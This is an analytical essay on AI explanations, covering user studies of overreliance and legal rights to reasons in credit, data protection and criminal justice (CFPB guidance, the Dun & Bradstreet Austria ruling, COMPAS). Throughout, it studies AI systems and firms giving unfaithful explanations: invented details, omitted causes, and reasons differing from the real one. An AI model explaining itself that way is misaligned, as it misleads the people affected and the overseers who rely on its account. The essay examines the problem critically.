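People can protect themselves from a bad explanation only if they read it closely enough to find the flaw. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 800 participants. Each saw one picture with a description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers inserted errors into most of the chains of reasoning and varied these errors separately from whether the verdict was right, which few experiments do.

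| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people noticed contradictions and fabrications, but most missed omissions. Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six AI models. People who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as people whose explanation had no error. Errors were harder to spot when the tone was confident (40.5% of participants reported one) than when it was cautious (50.4%). The tone didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed this effect.

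These omissions were missing steps in an argument about a picture that the participants could see. The invented lender's explanation, "your income was too low", omits a cause, and the applicant can see nothing that would reveal it. She would probably do even worse than the participants, but the experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers edited the reasoning themselves and didn't test whether it described what had produced the verdict.

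Some people hardly read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In one case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, the researchers hid an instruction in its explanation telling readers to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those who saw the explanation missed the instruction. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them, which suggests they saw little reason to check it.

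The same participants improved from 65.5% correct on their own to 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestions. These figures include a group that saw suggestions without explanations, so they don't show that the explanations helped. The AI alone was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so people would have done about as well by following it every time.

### Clinicians, robots and average results

Online volunteers may have little reason to read carefully, so evidence from professionals is especially useful. In a 2023 trial in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced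 the prediction.

The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these models highlighted areas that had no bearing on the disease, which could have alerted clinicians to the bias. But the models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance. About two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be biased in this way, so they may not have known what to look for.

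The trial is useful because it tests whether a correct explanation of a wrong answer helps people notice the error. If the maps did show what the biased model relied on, they were reasonably faithful, but they still failed to protect most patients. A faithful explanation prevents a mistake only if the reader recognises that the model's reason is bad. A loan officer would probably be alarmed to read "The postcode decided this case", but a coloured patch on an X-ray requires interpretation.

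Across many tasks, explanations seem to make little difference on average. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. People and AI together typically did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Such an average can include large effects in opposite directions, since explanations that help with one task may mislead people in another. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people decided less accurately with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone.

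An experiment with a robot shows that what makes people trust a system can differ from what makes it work. Mark Edmonds and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. One component planned the sequence of actions in symbols, and another used touch to predict the next action. The robot performed best with both. People trusted it more after watching a live display of its symbolic plan, and a short written summary had less effect. A display of the forces on the robot's hand had little effect on trust, even though touch contributed substantially to the robot's success.

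The symbolic display showed a plan that the robot did use, but it omitted the part of the process that people found hard to read. If a company chose explanations by how much trust they created, it would tend to show users only the symbolic half of such a system.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations reduce overreliance when checking them is much easier than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes in which an AI suggested which exit was reachable. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could trace the route themselves. On hard ones, an explanation that marked the AI's route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, since they only had to check whether the route crossed a wall. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

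Most explanations of loan decisions or diagnoses offer no such check. A bar chart showing income as the main factor doesn't help a loan officer judge whether the applicant will repay. Sources can help with factual questions, because the reader can look them up. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when they were given sources or could see inconsistencies.

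Truthful warnings can also help. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two AI-written answers to the same question, one of which the researchers had made worse by giving the AI poorer material or none. Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. This rose to 165 after they saw explanations that linked the better answer to its sources or disclosed what the worse one lacked. But some explanations stated outright that the worse answer had no traceable origin, which nearly told participants which one to choose. Participants also compared the same pair twice, so they may have guessed what the researchers wanted, and there were only 21 of them. A real system would also have to detect which of its answers were weak before it could warn users.

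Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with decisions about healthy food, in one version by having people decide for themselves first. Such measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people found them more demanding and liked them less. A lender could require them of its loan officers more easily than a chatbot company could require them of customers, because loan officers have to use whatever system the lender provides.

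Feedback may be more effective than any of these, because it shows users whether the advice is good. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, an assistant that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong four times. In a second experiment without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so four conversations had not made participants warier of the assistant that had been wrong.

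Even with feedback, 61% followed an adviser that had been wrong every time when they felt unsure about the last question, compared with 21% when they had answered it with great confidence. A loan officer gets much slower feedback, because a default may take years. She never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid, so she can't learn from experience that the network refuses too many good applicants.

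### Varying faithfulness separately from correctness

These experiments show that convincing reasons can make people accept wrong answers, but few show how much harm comes from *unfaithful* reasons. A network may accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer or misreport how it reached a right one, so an experiment that compares good explanations of right answers with bad explanations of wrong ones can't separate the effect of unfaithfulness from the effect of error. The closest result in these papers comes from Manasi Sharma and others (2024), cited by Palod and colleagues. Participants who saw only one kind of explanation trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. The study measured the trust people reported, and they might have behaved differently.

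A cleaner experiment would need a model whose real reasons are known, such as the invented lender's network. Researchers could give it past applications with known repayment outcomes and choose equal numbers of right and wrong decisions. For each refusal in postcode A where the postcode was decisive, they would write one explanation that named the postcode and another that named only income. Both explanations would need the same length and tone, and a separate group of readers should find them equally plausible. Other participants would see the decision alone or with a sentence that gave no reason. Repeating the experiment with a lower error rate would show whether the results hold for a more accurate network.

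Besides accepting or rejecting the decision, participants should predict what the network would do if the postcode or the income changed, and advise the applicant on how to get a loan. An unfaithful explanation might not affect whether people accept the refusal but still lead them to give her bad advice, and an experiment that measured only acceptance would miss that harm.

The groups would also have to be much larger than the false-trust study's 25 people per condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one that study found between showing the answer alone and showing arguments on both sides, each group would need to judge about 740 wrong decisions. At four per person, that means at least 185 people per group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

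## Cases from credit, criminal justice and data protection law

A misleading explanation does little harm to a volunteer in an experiment, but someone refused credit may need the real reason to correct an error in her file or contest the decision. Both US and EU law entitle her to that reason. Disputes over these rights show what regulators and judges accept as an explanation, and occasionally expose one that seems to have been false.

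### What an American lender must disclose

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants a statement of specific reasons. The detailed rules are in Regulation B and its official commentary, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, quotes in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It must also follow these rules:

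- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- If the real reason isn't on the lender's standard form, the lender may not tick the closest one instead.
- The lender must name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

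Telling the invented applicant only that "your income was too low" would break the second rule, because it omits her postcode. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It could lawfully write "postcode and income" without telling her that the same income was enough in postcode B. US law therefore requires only part of what Barez and colleagues mean by a faithful explanation, because the lender must name the important factors but need not say how they combined.

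That is enough for one of the law's purposes, letting people correct mistakes. An applicant who reads "missed payments" and has never missed one knows what to dispute. But a list of factors is less useful for another purpose, helping people improve their chances, because it doesn't show how much would have to change.

### How lenders turn a score into reasons

Choosing the principal reasons takes some calculation even when the model is a simple scorecard. The official commentary accepts several methods, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or making the same comparison with all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60.

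| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| Time in job | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 62 | 65 |

She lost the most points on income (6) when compared with people who barely passed. When compared with everyone, she lost the most on time in her job (8) and the least on income. Both methods are lawful and calculated correctly, but they produce different main reasons. So the "principal reason" depends partly on the comparison group, even when anyone can read the whole model.

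A neural network has no column of points to read off, so the lender has to construct one. It can do so as follows:

1. It picks a comparison group, such as recently approved applicants.
2. It uses an attribution method such as SHAP to score how far each input moved her result away from the group's.
3. It sets aside the inputs that helped her and combines related ones. A dozen measures of card debt might become one item.
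4. It takes the largest items, usually no more than four, and prints a standard phrase for each, known as a reason code.

SHAP's limits affect the second step, and the standard phrases can introduce another error. Suppose a network refuses an applicant because her card balance fell suddenly, a pattern it has learned to associate with people moving debt elsewhere. If the lender uses the phrase "balances too high" for every measure of card debt, it will give her a false reason even if it has identified the right input.

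In a footnote to its circular, the CFPB warns that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

### Whether the guidance on opaque models still stands

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender still owes specific reasons when its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them, and that it may not use such an algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving accurate reasons. Failing to understand its own methods is no defence. Giving no reason and giving a false one are both illegal, so a lender facing the dilemma has to find an accurate explanation or use a different model.

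A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the sample forms. The CFPB wrote that if an algorithm refused someone credit because of her profession, the phrase "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender considered profession a guide to future income. One law firm, in its blog post *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), complained of the CFPB's "overt suspicion towards AI and machine learning".

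Neither circular is in effect today, because the CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), published by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, lists the 2023 circular. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out in its summary of the withdrawal notice (2025) that the CFPB did not dispute anything in the documents. Its stated policy was to avoid issuing guidance, and it left open the possibility of reinstating some of the documents.

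The withdrawal didn't remove the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't affect the notice of reasons. The trade magazine National Mortgage Professional reports that the CFPB restated the duty in a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. This may be a mistaken reference to the 2022 circular, which has almost the same number and content.

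One of the April changes does make an accurate reason less useful. Regulation B no longer recognises claims of "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group far more than another. An applicant who learns that she was refused credit because of her postcode, and suspects that it stands in for ethnicity, could previously challenge the refusal under Regulation B without showing that the lender meant to discriminate. To do that now, she would need another law.

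Unlike applicants, CFPB examiners can also inspect a lender's models. In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from examinations of lenders that used credit scoring models. *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), from the same law firm's blog, called the findings the agency's clearest directives so far on several matters, including how lenders derive reasons from machine-learning models. Examiners could rerun a random sample of refusals to measure how often the printed reasons are wrong. An Austrian case shows that lawsuits can't measure this.

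### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough.

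A company had given a woman a score and told her that it did so by giving "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court held that this explanation was insufficient, because she couldn't tell from it how the company had arrived at her score. Similarly, if a lender said it had weighed age, address and sex equally, an applicant still wouldn't know which had counted against her.

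The company then disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, reasoning that the company had already complied. When CK appealed, the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert and found clear signs that the company's information was false. The score CK had received indicated very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

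The discrepancy has at least two possible explanations. Dun & Bradstreet may have misdescribed its method, or it may have accurately described an equally weighted calculation that the phone company didn't use. Either way, the explanation it gave her didn't account for the refusal. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a recent ruling on a stated reason that differed from the actual one, though the EU's highest court left it to the Austrian court to establish the discrepancy.

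CK noticed the problem because she was refused despite a very good score. If the company had sent her a mediocre score and blamed her income, she would probably have believed it. She also pursued the matter for more than five years over a cheap phone contract, which few people would do. Courts therefore mostly see false explanations that are easy to notice and that someone is stubborn enough to challenge. CK's case shows that a company can give someone information that doesn't match the decision, but such cases can't show how often this happens.

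### What the Court of Justice requires

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to tell her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Under an earlier ruling, a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily.

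The Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that this amounts to a genuine right to an explanation. The GDPR also gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and the Court reasoned that they can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and easily understood form.

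Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either of them. The same objection applies to giving a refused applicant a printout of a network's activations. A vague summary may be easy to read, but it also fails because it doesn't show which of her data the company used or how it reached the result. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

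In effect, the Court requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable, which is the combination that critics of neural networks consider unavailable. It also suggested how a company might provide one. The Austrian court could decide that it is enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The invented lender could write:

*We refused you because you earn 30,000 and live in postcode A. We would have approved you on the same income in postcode B, or in postcode A on an income above 80,000.*

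This is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The Court didn't address how a company with hundreds of inputs should choose which changes to report.

The Court also did not give CK the means to check for herself whether the explanation was accurate. The expert in Vienna had wanted the company to hand over the formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The Court ruled instead that if a company believes such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a judge or the data protection authority, who then decides how much the person concerned may see. The Court also held that EU law rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. If the Austrian court confirms that the profile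 behind the refusal differed from the score the company had sent CK, the company must also explain why.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a bank might avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions by people who rely on an AI system's output, according to *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry.

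The article applies to "high-risk" systems on a list that includes credit scoring but not fraud detection. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If a credit agency calculates the score and a phone company acts on it, she can probably ask the agency, according to the manual. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

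"Main elements of the decision" is a loose standard, and the article contains no detailed instructions for meeting it. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant after seeing a low score from a neural network. The bank could explain that the officer gave the score great weight and was also concerned about the applicant's debts. This explanation might describe the officer's decision faithfully but reveal nothing about why the network gave the applicant such a low score.

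The start date of this right is also unclear. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone three sections of its rules on high-risk systems, because the technical standards companies need were late, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. For credit scoring, those sections now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in *Article 113* does not postpone it, so by the timetable's wording it already applies.

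But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until December 2027 no credit scoring system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that if lawmakers had wanted to postpone her right, they would have listed it with the postponed sections. The start dates alone don't settle the question, and until a court does, an applicant facing a fully automated refusal has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

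### COMPAS and the guesses of outsiders

If a company keeps its method secret, outsiders can only infer how the method works from its results. The best-known attempt is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of the COMPAS risk score. Julia Angwin and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those not charged, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high risk.

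Using a statistical model that Rudin criticises, ProPublica estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after controlling for sex, age, and earlier and later offences.

Her main objection concerns age, which the model divided into three broad bands. An invented score shows how that could mislead. It uses only age, and gives a 19-year-old 10 points and a 24-year-old 6:

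| Defendants under 25 | Aged 19 | Aged 24 | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 70 | 30 | 8.8 |
| White | 30 | 70 | 7.2 |

An analyst who knows only that all 200 people are under 25 will find that black defendants score 1.6 points higher than white defendants in the same age band. She may well conclude that the score uses race, but it uses only age, and the gap disappears if she compares 19-year-olds with other 19-year-olds.

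In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct the real score from the Florida data. They found that it seems to fall with age along a curve. Once they had subtracted this curve, they no longer needed race to explain the scores, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The developer had described the effect of age as a straight line, so its account of its own model may have been wrong too.

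Their reconstruction is also an outsider's inference, so it can't prove that COMPAS ignores race. It shows that the scores are compatible with both a model that uses race and one that doesn't. ProPublica's finding about error rates is unaffected, because it concerns what happened to defendants, not how COMPAS works. Rudin would call it a summary of predictions. A county deciding whether to keep using COMPAS should take the finding seriously whichever account of the formula is right.

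### Secrecy and complexity

A defendant can't find out why COMPAS gave him a high score, though if Rudin is right, people could follow the calculation once its owner published it. The Austrian case seems similar, since the expert assumed there was a formula for Dun & Bradstreet to disclose. In both cases the immediate obstacle was the company's refusal to disclose its method. A large neural network, by contrast, would remain opaque even if the bank published every weight.

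The critics' argument is about complexity, so neither case is good evidence for it. But secrecy can leave people with the same two bad options. CK could have no real explanation or one that didn't fit the facts, and defendants in Florida could have no explanation or competing reconstructions by journalists and academics. A company can create this situation just by keeping a simple scorecard confidential, and it has a commercial motive to do so.

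In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had consulted his COMPAS risk score and the company that made it wouldn't disclose how it weighed the facts about him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the score, and that the score had not determined the sentence. But it required future presentence reports that included a score to warn judges that the method is proprietary.

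Checking the inputs would have caught a wrong birth date or a conviction that wasn't his, but it couldn't have shown Loomis whether his age or his record had produced the high score. He therefore couldn't argue that the score gave either too much weight. In the United States, a borrower who is refused credit has a clearer right to the reasons for her score than Loomis had to the reasons for his.

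A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but understanding a complex model takes more work. Under the Court of Justice's procedure, a judge who received a simple scorecard could see from it why someone like CK was rejected. If the model were a neural network, the judge would need an expert to rerun the application with different details changed. Those tests could show which facts decided the case, but not how the network combined them.
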